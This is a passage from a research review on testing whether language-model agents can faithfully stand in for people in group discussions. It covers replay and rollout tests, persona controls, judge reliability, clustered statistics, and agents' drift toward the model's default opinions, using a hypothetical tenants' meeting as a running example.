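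People wrote all the opinions that shaped the draft, even when agents wrote every critique. Each agent wrote only once, and no other participant read its critique. Its mistakes could affect the revision but couldn't lead to further mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the compounding errors that make longer interactions difficult.

Nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the critiques written for them or the resulting statements. The study relied on a model's estimates of their agreement instead, which Jarrett and colleagues name as a limitation. That model came from the same line of research as the mediator, which its developers had trained to write statements that people approve of, so the two may miss the same problems.

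The payoff measure was an average difference across the people whose critiques were replaced. Gains and losses can probably offset each other in that average, so a result of "no degradation" could include some participants who did better and others who did worse. When an agent replaced only one person, the measure also left out the effect on the rest of the group. If Ruth's agent changed the statement in a way that made Omar worse off, for example, his loss wouldn't count.

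Fine-tuning trained the models to give high probability to human critiques, not to produce equal outcomes, so the good payoff results were a by-product. Jarrett and colleagues suggest training for equal outcomes directly but didn't try it.

### Later tests with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with newer models. The closest successors replace different parts of a discussion.

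In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents take people's places in electing a group leader. In the human version, 748 people discussed a survival exercise called Lost at Sea in groups of four. Each person rated their willingness to lead, and the group elected one of the two who gave the highest ratings. The researchers then gave each agent one person's survey answers and demographic details, along with the transcript of the group's discussion, and had it supply that person's rating and vote.

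In groups where people could see each other's names and pronouns, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same leader as the humans 46% of the time. Picking a member at random would be right 25% of the time. Picking one of the men at random would be right about 32% of the time, because each group had equal numbers of men and non-men, and 65% of the groups elected a man. The 46% is still hard to judge because nobody measured how often the same four people would elect the same leader again.

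Qian and colleagues had also tried letting agents write the discussion, but they kept the human transcripts because the agents' conversations went in directions that the human ones never did. Shao, whose simulated groups reached consensus too often, had agents write the whole discussion using a 2026 DeepSeek model. Replacing people also increased the number of participants who posted, because almost every agent wrote messages, even when it stood in for someone who had stayed silent.

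Agents may represent people least faithfully when they write opinions for them, a step that Jarrett and colleagues left to people. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where people's agents write opinions and rank possible group statements while their users are away. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes about their users were more alike (an average similarity of 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions were written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues did not compare the resulting group statements with what the users would have produced themselves, so the study doesn't measure outcome fidelity.

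### Agents among live people

Jarrett and colleagues and Qian and colleagues used logs of past discussions. This costs little and lets researchers compare each agent's contribution with a real person's. But it works only up to the point where someone would have responded to the agent's words. In the consensus experiment, nobody would have responded, because participants saw only the mediator's statements and the discussion ended with the revision. But if an agent's remark replaced Ruth's second remark in a transcript of the tenants' meeting, Omar's reply would still answer what Ruth originally said. From then on, you would have to simulate Omar too or put the agent in a meeting with the real Omar.

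A live test records Omar's real reaction but has no matching meeting to compare it with, because the same four tenants can't meet once with Ruth and once with her agent without the first meeting affecting the second. Researchers therefore compare groups that contain agents with other groups that don't. This measures the average effect of replacing people, not the effect of replacing Ruth specifically.

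Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, ran an early experiment of this kind with students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Of the 37 six-player games, ten had only humans, ten had only agents, and 17 had three humans and three agents. Players had an hour of private one-to-one text chats about which of four diets, from vegan to omnivorous, best balanced nutrition and the climate. They earned points for changing someone's mind and for ending the game with the most popular opinion. The researchers told the humans about the agents only afterwards.

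After each chat, both players could change their opinion. Adding up the counts from all three types of game gives the following rates.

| | After talking to a human | After talking to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who changed their opinion | 13% (39 of 295) | 3% (4 of 134) |
| Agents that changed their opinion | 32% (43 of 134) | 21% (152 of 720) |

The agents rarely persuaded humans but were often persuaded by them. In Flamino and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between players and games, the odds of a human changing opinion were about six times higher after a chat with another human than after a chat with an agent. Replacing a person with an agent therefore removed someone who could persuade the others and added someone who was easy to persuade. Either change could alter a group's decision, even if the agent started with exactly the same opinion as the person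 it replaced.

The agents also changed how the humans behaved. Humans in mixed games used more words related to the topic than humans in all-human games, and they were often slower to reply. A replay that kept the original human messages would miss both effects.

The agents in these games had invented personas, made up of a favourite diet and settings for stubbornness, confidence and grammar, so the study couldn't test whether an agent matched a particular person. Its agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, and some of their failures were crude. Fourteen humans identified an agent during a game, sometimes because it had replied to itself or left abruptly when it reached its message limit. The figures show how people reacted to those agents and shouldn't be used to predict reactions to current ones.

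A more recent live experiment suggests that the effect of replacing a few people doesn't predict the effect of replacing many. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. Players were randomly paired each round, earned more when their descriptions matched, and knew that some partners might be AI. The similarity of the final descriptions was 0.70 with no AI agents, 0.75 with three, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with twelve and 0.73 with eighteen. Judging by the number of participants, there was only one group at each level, so some of the variation may reflect differences between groups.

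The groups with three and eighteen agents reached about the same level of agreement, but on different descriptions. The common vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle" and "square" with eighteen. With eighteen agents, the humans also reported less agreement with the description their group had settled on.

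## How should an interactive test be designed?

A test of an agent should start with a written claim, because the claim determines what data to collect and what result would refute it. The claim can be about one person or a population, and about choices or outcomes.

| | Choices | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Ruth's agent says what she would say after the same history | Ruth's meeting ends as it would have with her in it |
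| A population | Agents make each kind of choice as often as tenants do | Groups with agents reach each result as often as groups without them |

A researcher needs to observe many of Ruth's choices to show that her agent chooses as she would. Showing that groups with agents reach the usual results requires many groups, but the researcher needs to know very little about each member. Ruth would care most about whether her own meeting would end the same way with the agent in her place, which is the hardest claim to test because that meeting happens only once.

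Researchers should also fix the analysis in advance. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, simulated first conversations between strangers and compared how much the agents liked each other with how much the real people had. Before looking at any outcomes, they fixed the choice of test cases, the versions of the agent, the baselines and the main comparison. They then changed several settings and ran a second round, in which their basic agent's correlation with the real ratings rose from 0.231 to 0.277. They label that round exploratory because they had already seen the outcomes.

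### Keep the test meeting out of the agent

If Ruth's persona contains anything she said in the test meeting, a good score may only show that the model can copy. The safest material for a persona comes from other occasions. Ye and colleagues used recordings of 1,656 video calls between strangers, many of whom had taken part in several calls. To simulate a call, they gave each agent the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from their other calls, with names and places masked. They chose 355 test calls with 710 different participants.

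Researchers who fine-tune a model also have to keep the test groups and topics out of the training data. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing 107 contentious topics. They split the data in two ways, to test models on new groups discussing familiar topics and on new groups discussing new topics. The results sometimes differed. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small model, reduced its error in predicting how far public opinions within a group would converge from 0.84 to 0.73 for new groups discussing familiar topics. On new topics, the error was 0.79 before fine-tuning and 0.81 after.

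Chuang and colleagues gave each agent the person's opening opinion on the topic, their reasons and their first public post. This is fair when the claim is about how discussion changes people, but it does not test whether an agent could have supplied the opening opinion itself, which Ruth's agent may have to do.

### Real history, then the agents' own

In a human-history test, the agent reads what the real participants said up to some point and writes the next contribution for the person it represents. The researcher scores that contribution, then replaces it with the real one before moving on. In a full rollout, agents write everything after the starting point, and their contributions stay in the record.

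Chuang and colleagues ran both tests and found larger errors in the full rollouts. The gap is a rough estimate of how much the agents' own errors add. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to predict people's next messages reduced its error in predicting their public opinions by 0.25 points on a six-point scale in the human-history test, and by 0.44 points in the full rollout. The gap therefore shrank by about 0.19 points, as you would expect if smaller mistakes at each turn led to less accumulated error.

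The estimate is rough because a rollout removes the person's own earlier words as well as adding errors. In a real history, Ruth's second remark helps the agent predict her third.

Even perfect agents would show a gap between human-history tests and rollouts. Suppose Omar is equally likely to open the meeting by talking about repairs or about money, and the discussion then follows his lead. In the real meeting he talked about repairs. A human-history test that starts after his opening gives perfect agents a record about repairs, and they continue it well. A rollout that starts before his opening will be about money half the time, although nothing is wrong with the agents. Researchers should therefore run many rollouts and check whether the real meeting looks like one of them, instead of comparing a single rollout with the real transcript.

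### Replace one participant, then all

A full rollout, in which agents replace every participant, also can't show whose agent caused a failure. Replacing one participant at a time can show this, because everyone else stays human. But the mechanism may mask a single bad agent's errors, as the mediator probably did in Jarrett and colleagues' study, so a researcher should also test with everyone replaced, and preferably with some numbers of agents in between.

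Unless the agent contributes only once, tests that keep some participants human need live people rather than transcripts.

### Score contributions, changes and results separately

Chuang and colleagues use three scores. The first is the average distance between the agent's stated opinion and the person's. The second compares how far each one's opinion moved during the discussion. The third compares the change in the group's spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation.

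Suppose the tenants rate "we should withhold the rent" from 1 to 6, and their agents start from the same ratings as they do.

| | Before | Person after | Agent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Omar | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Joan | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Pavel | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The simulation matches the group result exactly, because both sets of final ratings contain a 3, two 4s and a 5. But each agent's final rating is one point away from that of the person it represents. In the real meeting, only Ruth changed her rating, by two points, whereas in the simulation all four agents changed theirs by one point.

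The error in change is one point, the same as the error in the final opinion. The two errors are always equal when the agent and the person start from the same rating, because subtracting the same number from both final ratings leaves the difference between them unchanged. The error in change then adds no information, so a researcher should also report how many people moved and in which direction.

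The test should score whether the agent speaks as well as what it says. Chuang and colleagues fixed the order of speakers in their tests, so the model only had to supply the words. Such a test can't detect an agent that talks when Ruth would have stayed silent.

### The conversation nobody had

All these comparisons are limited by having a record of only the conversation that people actually had. Once Ruth's agent says something she didn't say, Omar's agent may reply with something Omar never said, and from then on there is no record of what Ruth would have done. Collecting more data about the original meeting can't fill this gap, because the new conversation took place only among agents. Three methods partly address this problem.

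**Different partners.** If Ruth has several conversations with different people, a researcher can separate what she does with everyone from what she does with one person. Psychologists have a tool for this, the social relations model, which Kenny (2021) dates to his work with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s. In the notation of *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, person i's response to person j is

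yᵢⱼ = β + pᵢ + tⱼ + rᵢⱼ.

Here β is the average across everyone, pᵢ is how i tends to treat people (the actor effect), tⱼ is how people tend to treat j (the partner effect), and rᵢⱼ is what is particular to how i treats j (the pair effect). Suppose we score how readily each tenant gives way to each of the others, from 0 to 10, and the average is 4. Ruth gives way 2 points more than average, and people give way to Joan 1 point more than average, so Ruth's expected score with Joan is 7. If she scores 3, because they once fell out over a parking space, the pair effect is −4. An agent that captured only Ruth's general tendency to give way could pass a test with Omar and fail badly with Joan.

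Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, explains that the social relations model needs groups of at least four when everyone in a group interacts with everyone else. It also needs repeated measurements to tell a pair effect from chance, and it can't be used if each person belongs to only one pair. The discussions that Chuang and colleagues recorded have a suitable structure because each participant chatted with each of the other three in turn.

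Researchers usually use the model to estimate how much behaviour varies across people, partners and pairs, so it suits claims about a population better than claims about Ruth. It also shows a limit of building agents from other conversations. Ruth's other conversations show how she treats people, and Joan's show how people treat Joan, but neither set includes the argument about the parking space. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites the model as a reason to condition an agent on its relationship to a particular partner as well as on its own role.

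A researcher can test whether many simulated meetings produce the same distribution of results as many real ones. If the agents for each of 50 groups accept a rent rise in 60% of their simulated meetings, about 30 of the real groups should have accepted it. A single real meeting can't test the 60% figure, because acceptance would also be unsurprising if the true probability were 40% or 90%.

The distribution of opinion in a group can hide changes in individual members' views. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a South Korean panel that met in 2017 to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before a three-day session and 59.2% after it. The organisers did not release individual answers from those surveys, so we can't tell whether almost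 nobody changed sides or many people did so in opposite directions.

After the agents have talked among themselves, Ruth can read the transcript. The most useful procedure is to stop it just before her agent speaks, ask her what she would say, and only then show her what the agent said. Comparing her answer with the agent's shows how well it predicted her, and her reaction shows whether she endorses what it said. Jarrett and colleagues consider human endorsement the strongest basis for calling something a representative.

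Ruth's answers are still imperfect evidence. She is reading calmly at home rather than arguing with Pavel, and she may accept a remark because it is better than the one she would have made. Researchers could mix in some remarks from another tenant's agent, without telling her which are which, to see whether she accepts anything that sounds reasonable.

### What each control rules out

An agent can score well for reasons unrelated to the person or the discussion. Each control removes or replaces one part of the test to see whether the score depends on it.

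| Control | What changes | What it rules out if the score drops |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | The model knows nothing about the person | Any sensible participant would have scored as well |
| Another person's persona | Ruth's agent gets Omar's data | Rich detail helps, whoever it describes |
| No sight of peers | Each agent reads only its own earlier remarks | The model changes its opinions unprompted by others |
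| Another group's transcript | The prediction uses a conversation among other people | The personas alone carry the information |

A test needs both persona controls, another person's persona and no persona, because they measure different things. Ye and colleagues trained an adjustment to the model's internal workings for each person, to make it talk more like them. The model predicted a person's speech less well with someone else's adjustment than with their own, so the adjustments did contain something specific to each person. But the person's own adjustment was no better than no adjustment, so the method would have looked successful if only the first comparison had been made.

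Jang and colleagues used two controls to test whether discussion changes the agents' opinions. In the first, the agents answered the opinion question again without any discussion, and 16% of the main model's answers changed. In the second, called a sealed monologue, each agent argued for three rounds but saw only its own words. Comparing the monologue with re-asking isolates the effect of an agent's own arguments, and comparing the discussion with the monologue isolates the effect of its peers. In five of the six models, groups ended with nearly the same average balance of opinion whether or not the agents could read each other's words.

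A simple statistical baseline shows whether the test needs a language model at all. It should have at least as much information about the person as the agent has. Ye and colleagues predicted liking from questionnaires and from the ratings people had given and received in other calls. Chuang and colleagues fitted the DeGroot model, a standard formula in which people move part of the way towards whoever they talk to. For public opinions, the fitted rule was

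new opinion = 0.857 × own opinion + 0.143 × partner's opinion.

Under this rule, if Ruth is at 2 and her partner is at 5, she moves to 2.43. An agent that can't beat the rule may still write realistic messages, but it adds nothing to the prediction of opinions. Chuang and colleagues also added random errors to the people's own ratings and scored the result, which helps readers judge how large a given error is.

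Running each conversation several times shows how much of a result is due to chance. Ye and colleagues simulated each conversation four times. For the basic agent, agreement between single runs was 0.41, where 1 is perfect, so results from one run per conversation would have been mostly noise. The mean of four runs has a reliability of about 0.74, by the standard formula for averages (4 × 0.41 / (1 + 3 × 0.41)).

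### Judges and prior knowledge

Most of these studies use a language model as a judge to score text, and the judge can be wrong too. Jang and colleagues dropped GPT-6-sol as a judge after finding that it rated the quality of its own justifications at 2.75 out of 3, while other judges gave them 1.95.

Chuang and colleagues had a model rate the opinion in each message, and people agreed with its labels about 90% of the time. A second model's ratings correlated with the first's at 0.89 to 0.93 in human-history tests and 0.82 to 0.92 in full rollouts, so model ratings may be a little less reliable in full rollouts, the more important test.

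The judge should stay the same when the agent changes. In their first round, Ye and colleagues let fine-tuned agents rate their own conversations, and the ratings hardly agreed between runs. Some of the apparent damage to the agents came from fine-tuning making them worse judges. In the second round, the original model rated everything, including the real calls, and its score on those is a ceiling for that judge. If it can predict liking from the real call but not from the simulated one, the simulation has lost the information. If it fails on both, the problem may be the judge.

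A model may also know the outcome from its training data. All six models that Jang and colleagues tested could state what the Korean panel had recommended, so the researchers reran the simulation with a fictional name for the power plant. No model came more than two percentage points closer to the real panel and three moved further away, so prior knowledge did not explain the mismatch. But a model might recognise a famous case under a false name, so unpublished discussions are a stronger safeguard.

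### Count groups, not people

Four tenants who have just talked are not four independent observations. They heard the same arguments, and one tenant's bad mood affected them all. Kenny (2024), in *Unit of Analysis*, advises against treating the individual as the unit of analysis when members of the same group are more similar, or less similar, than members of different groups.

The cost depends on the within-group correlation, which is 0 if group members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With n groups of m people and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

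n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

*Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* applies this formula to heart cells from the same rat, and it works equally well for tenants from the same meeting. With 100 groups of four and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the formula gives 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), so the 400 participants provide as much information about an average as about 210 unconnected people would.

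A correlation of 0.3 is high by the standards of medical research. Zyzanski, Flocke and Dickinson's *On the Nature and Analysis of Clustered Data* reports guidelines that treat 0.05 as small and 0.15 as large. At 0.15, the effective sample would be about 276. But people in a discussion group spend an hour arguing with each other, which patients of the same doctor usually don't, so the correlation within discussion groups could well be higher than among patients.

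When the outcome is the group's decision, 100 groups give only 100 observations, however strongly their members' responses are correlated. Running each simulated group fifty times doesn't add any, because the number of real groups stays the same. Kenny recommends multilevel models, which analyse people and groups together and estimate from the data how much members of a group resemble each other. Groups that discuss the same topic may also resemble each other, so Chuang and colleagues kept all the observations on a topic together when they calculated their uncertainty.

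### A test plan for the tenants

Suppose a researcher wants to test two claims. The first is that agents make choices specific to the tenants they represent. The second is that replacing one tenant in four with an agent changes the rent rise the group agrees on by no more than one percentage point on average.

1. Recruit 800 tenants from many buildings. Interview each of them and have them attend two meetings with other people, one about repairs and one about noise. Build the agents from this material, which must not mention rent rises. Do any fine-tuning on other people.
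2. Form 200 new groups of four to respond to an 8% rise. Each tenant privately states the highest rise they would accept, before and after the meeting, and the group agrees on one figure.
3. Choose 100 groups at random to meet as they are. In the other 100, an agent takes the place of one randomly chosen member. Tell everyone in advance that an agent may be present, so that suspicion affects both sets of groups alike.
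4. Use the 100 all-human transcripts for human-history tests and for ten full rollouts per group. Repeat these with the controls.
5. Show the absent tenants their agents' transcripts, stopping before each remark to ask what they would have said.

Before the first test meeting, the researcher writes down what would count as failure.

| Test | Failure |
|---|---|
| Human-history test | A tenant's own persona predicts their contributions no better than another tenant's, or no better than none |
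| Full rollout | The agents predict the agreed figure no better than the median of the four opening figures does |
| No sight of peers | The agents predict tenants' final private figures just as well when they can't read each other |
| One agent, three people | The average agreed rise differs from that of all-human groups by more than one percentage point |
| Asking afterwards | Tenants accept their own agent's remarks no more often than those of another tenant's agent |

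The live comparison needs care because a small study can easily find no significant difference. If agreed rises vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 groups of each kind give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 points on either side of the estimated difference. The agents pass only if the whole interval lies within one point of zero. An estimated difference of 0.3 points would pass, 1.8 would fail, and 0.8 would be inconclusive because the interval would run from 0.25 to 1.35. With only ten groups of each kind, even a difference of 1.5 points would not be statistically significant, and a researcher might wrongly report that the agents had made no difference.

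The researcher should also compare how many groups accept more than 5%, since averages hide differences in risk. The uncertainty in that comparison could be as much as ±14 percentage points, so this study would detect only a large difference.

The tests may give conflicting results. Suppose the agreed rises match, but another tenant's persona predicts Ruth's contributions as well as her own does. The agents might then be good enough for research on how tenants' meetings turn out, but Ruth would have no reason to think that her agent represented her.

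## Do agents' opinions move because of what other participants say?

An agent may change its position in a discussion because of another participant's argument, because of its own earlier words, or because it drifts back towards the answer the model gives without any persona. The transcript usually suggests the first cause. If Ruth's agent moves from 4% to 6% but would have done the same with no other participants, the change is not evidence of how she responds to Omar. Jang and colleagues tried to separate these causes.

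They first checked whether their agents' opinions matched people's before any discussion. They had a model answer as each of 640 invented Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, choosing between two policies on each of eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. They compared these choices with answers from two national surveys, which had 3,008 and 2,800 respondents.

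With GPT-6-sol, the main model of the six tested, agents differed from people by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The agents also agreed with one another far more than people did. Nearly all of them preferred flexible work to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another group did, the agents put the two groups in the same order in 49, reversed them in 51 and tied in 10, which is no better than chance.

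Measured by question, the gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts. Adding a life story didn't narrow it further (31 points). These personas described types of people, so the result doesn't carry over to a twin built from a two-hour interview.

### Six agents together, six agents alone

Jang and colleagues ran discussions among six agents, three from each side. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. A private survey recorded each agent's position before the discussion and after each round. In the basic version, the prompt did not state which side an agent had started on.

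Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides. On six of the seven questions that had enough agents on both sides, the initially even split became a clear majority. Language-model judges found that about 70% of the agents' remarks in the first round responded to a specific earlier point, rising to 94% in the third.

The researchers then ran the same agents as sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own words. The table shows the average number of GPT-6-sol agents, out of six, that favoured the first policy at the end. In every room, three favoured it at the start.

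| Question | Discussion | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewables or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare or curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Housing loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half an agent, even allowing for uncertainty. Talking seems to have been enough to move agents' opinions, whether or not anyone else was there. When agents answered the survey again without speaking, some answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split.

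Agents could still have influenced each other without changing the average. With three agents on each side, influence has no overall direction, so if Omar's agent wins over Ruth's in one room and Ruth's wins over Omar's in the next, the two shifts cancel out. Comparing each room's discussion with its matching monologue can detect such shifts. For GPT-6-sol, the two differed by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did. The excess was largest, at 1.20 agents, on the question of penalties or voluntary efforts, the only one that had divided its personas in the survey. On most of the other questions, agents talking alone had already gathered on one side, which left peers little to change.

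Opinion changes are harder to explain by persuasion in rooms that started unanimous. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol rooms ended with about the same opinions whether all six agents had started on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. GPT-6-luna agents who had all preferred a better school curriculum all ended up preferring more childcare, a view that nobody in the room had held. But because the agents' prompts didn't include their survey answers, the first speaker may already have argued for childcare.

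### One line that holds an agent in place

Adding one line to the first round's prompt that told the agent which side it supports stopped most of the movement. The share of agents changing sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models.

An agent's own speeches seem to keep it on the side it has argued for. In a separate run, agents argued for an assigned side in an opening statement, and none had left that side by the end. When the researchers hid agents' own speeches from them before the final survey, 47% of the agents changed sides. Hiding the speeches of a peer on the same side had no effect.

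Jang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may simply be treating the line as an instruction. Whatever the mechanism, anyone building an agent for Ruth faces a tradeoff. Without the line, her agent may drift away from her view before Omar has made a good argument, but adding it may make the agent resist an argument that would have persuaded her.

Giving an agent the person's real starting opinion seems to remove much of the agent's tendency to lean in one direction. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched agents one to one with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on a topic and then updated their opinions. When given the person's first opinion, five of six models showed no systematic lean in their final opinions. All six showed a lean when they had to generate the first opinion themselves.

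### Where the agents drift to

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found a similar drift two years earlier in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They staged debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a third agent told only "You are an American", which represented the model's default opinion. The third agent's opinion hardly changed, while the two partisans moved towards it, even in debates without the third agent.

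Republican agents also became more moderate when they talked only to other Republicans. By contrast, an experiment in England found that discussion among like-minded human party supporters made them more polarised.

To test whether the default was causing the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained a model on answers written from a Republican point of view, kept the agents' personas the same, and ran the debates again. The agents' opinions shifted towards Republican views. Nothing else in the debate had changed, so this is good evidence that the default causes agents' opinions to drift towards it.

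Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated the strength of that pull in conversations between two agents. The core of their model is

change in opinion = a × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + b × (default − own opinion),

where a is the partner's pull and b is the default's. Both weaken as the conversation goes on. Further terms allow for a habit of agreeing with any statement and for the first speaker's opening view. Across 12 topics, the default explained more of the movement than any other single factor in all six models. The partner mattered relatively more in the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because those two were less biased and changed their opinions less overall.

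### The Shin-Kori panel

The South Korean panel on nuclear power met in 2017, after the government suspended construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the 471 people who voted had received a 70-page sourcebook and attended a final session from 13 to 15 October. They recommended finishing the reactors (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

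For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents, each based on a real person who had answered the first survey. They sampled these people to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age, and gave each agent its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the question in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

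| | First survey | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

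All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's result. This also happened in the monologues, so hearing other agents was not necessary for it.

The panel's steady percentages leave out undecided people, whose share of the panel fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% at the end. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The process helped many people make up their minds but barely changed the balance between the sides. When agents could also choose "undecided", 11% to 67% did so at first, depending on the model, and 0% to 27% did so after the discussion.

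Telling each agent its person's real first answer brought the final results closer to the panel's, with 43% to 54% in favor of resuming. But this was mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take.

The models' knowledge of the real outcome may have made some simulations look more accurate than they were, rather than causing the mismatch. In the rerun with a fictional plant name, final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7% for GPT-6-luna and from 36.9% to 20.3% for Claude-Haiku-5.5, which put both further from the real panel.

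The agents received much less information and discussion than the panel did. Five facts describe a person poorly, and the agents got only a few hundred characters per side instead of a sourcebook. They exchanged three rounds of short remarks, while the panel had a three-day session with experts, questions and moderators. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off. Richer personas and a longer discussion might therefore do better. Without individual answers from the later surveys, nobody can tell whether any agent changed its mind as the person it represented did.

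### A second panel

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) also found that agents changed their opinions unrealistically. It compared agents with 526 American voters who read balanced material and discussed policy at a 2019 event called America in One Room. The voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the main experiment, agents built from 13 facts about each voter read the material but did not discuss it. Their hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, barely changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by 1.04 to 1.42 with three other models.

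The researchers then replaced the policy material with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both models they tested, more than three times the drop among people who deliberated. Since the agents' answers changed even when the reading was irrelevant, a change found only by comparing opinions before and after a discussion may not be due to the arguments.

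### The same argument from different speakers

Jang and colleagues tested whether it matters who makes an argument. They showed each Shin-Kori agent one argument against its current position, and attributed the same words to the agent's own last turn, to an expert, to another participant, or to nobody. The table shows how many agents moved to the side the argument supported.

| | No source | Another participant | Expert | Own last turn |
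|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 74.5% | 18.1% | 33.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 91.0% | 57.0% | 76.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.0% | 19.5% | 41.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 37.3% | 9.8% | 21.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 36.1% | 18.7% | 14.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 42.4% | 11.2% | 16.3% | 84.9% |

In every model, an argument was less persuasive when it was attributed to another participant than when it was unattributed. The effect of a peer's argument may be even smaller than it appears in the table. Depending on the model, 5% to 30% of answers change when the same question is asked again, so some of these agents would probably have switched anyway.

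The expert label also reduced switching in every model, so the agents may be discounting anything that comes from someone else, not just from peers. Labeling the argument as the agent's own gave it a different reason to switch, because the label implied that it had already changed its mind.

### Are agents too easily swayed by peers?

Other researchers have found that language models conform to their peers too readily. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports that all 11 models tested conformed. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* that 11 of 12 models were more conformist than the people they simulated.

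The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Jang and colleagues compared how agents respond to the same argument when it is labeled as coming from a peer or from another source, while Proma and colleagues compared models with people. An agent could give an argument less weight when it comes from a peer and still follow peers more than a person would. Nobody tested how people respond when only the source label changes.

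Drift can also look like conformity. Suppose the tenants' agents each state the highest rent rise they would accept, then move halfway towards a model default of 3%. Their figures converge even though none of them can see the others' figures.

| Agent | Start | Average of the other three | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | 2% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Omar's | 4% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Joan's | 6% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
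| Pavel's | 8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The agents end up closer together, although none has influenced another. A common measure of influence, which Proma and colleagues also used, correlates how far an agent starts from its peers' average with how much it changes. Here that correlation is a perfect 1. Drift probably doesn't fully explain Proma and colleagues' result, because they reminded each agent of its earlier rating and reasons, and a similar reminder stopped most of the movement in the Korean discussions.

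Drift can inflate other estimates too. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) estimated agents' susceptibility to their peers at above 80%, using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula in which people weigh their initial opinion against other people's. The formula has no term for a language model's default opinion, so it can count movement towards that default as peer influence.

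### What remains when drift is removed

Other participants account for some of the movement in agents' opinions, because opinions converge more in groups than when the same agents run alone. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss contested political topics for ten rounds and also ran the same agents alone. The variance of opinions (how spread out they are) fell by 44% on average when agents ran alone and by 70% to 86% in groups, depending on which agents could read which others. In 98 of 108 runs, opinions ended less varied in the group than among the same agents alone. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side.

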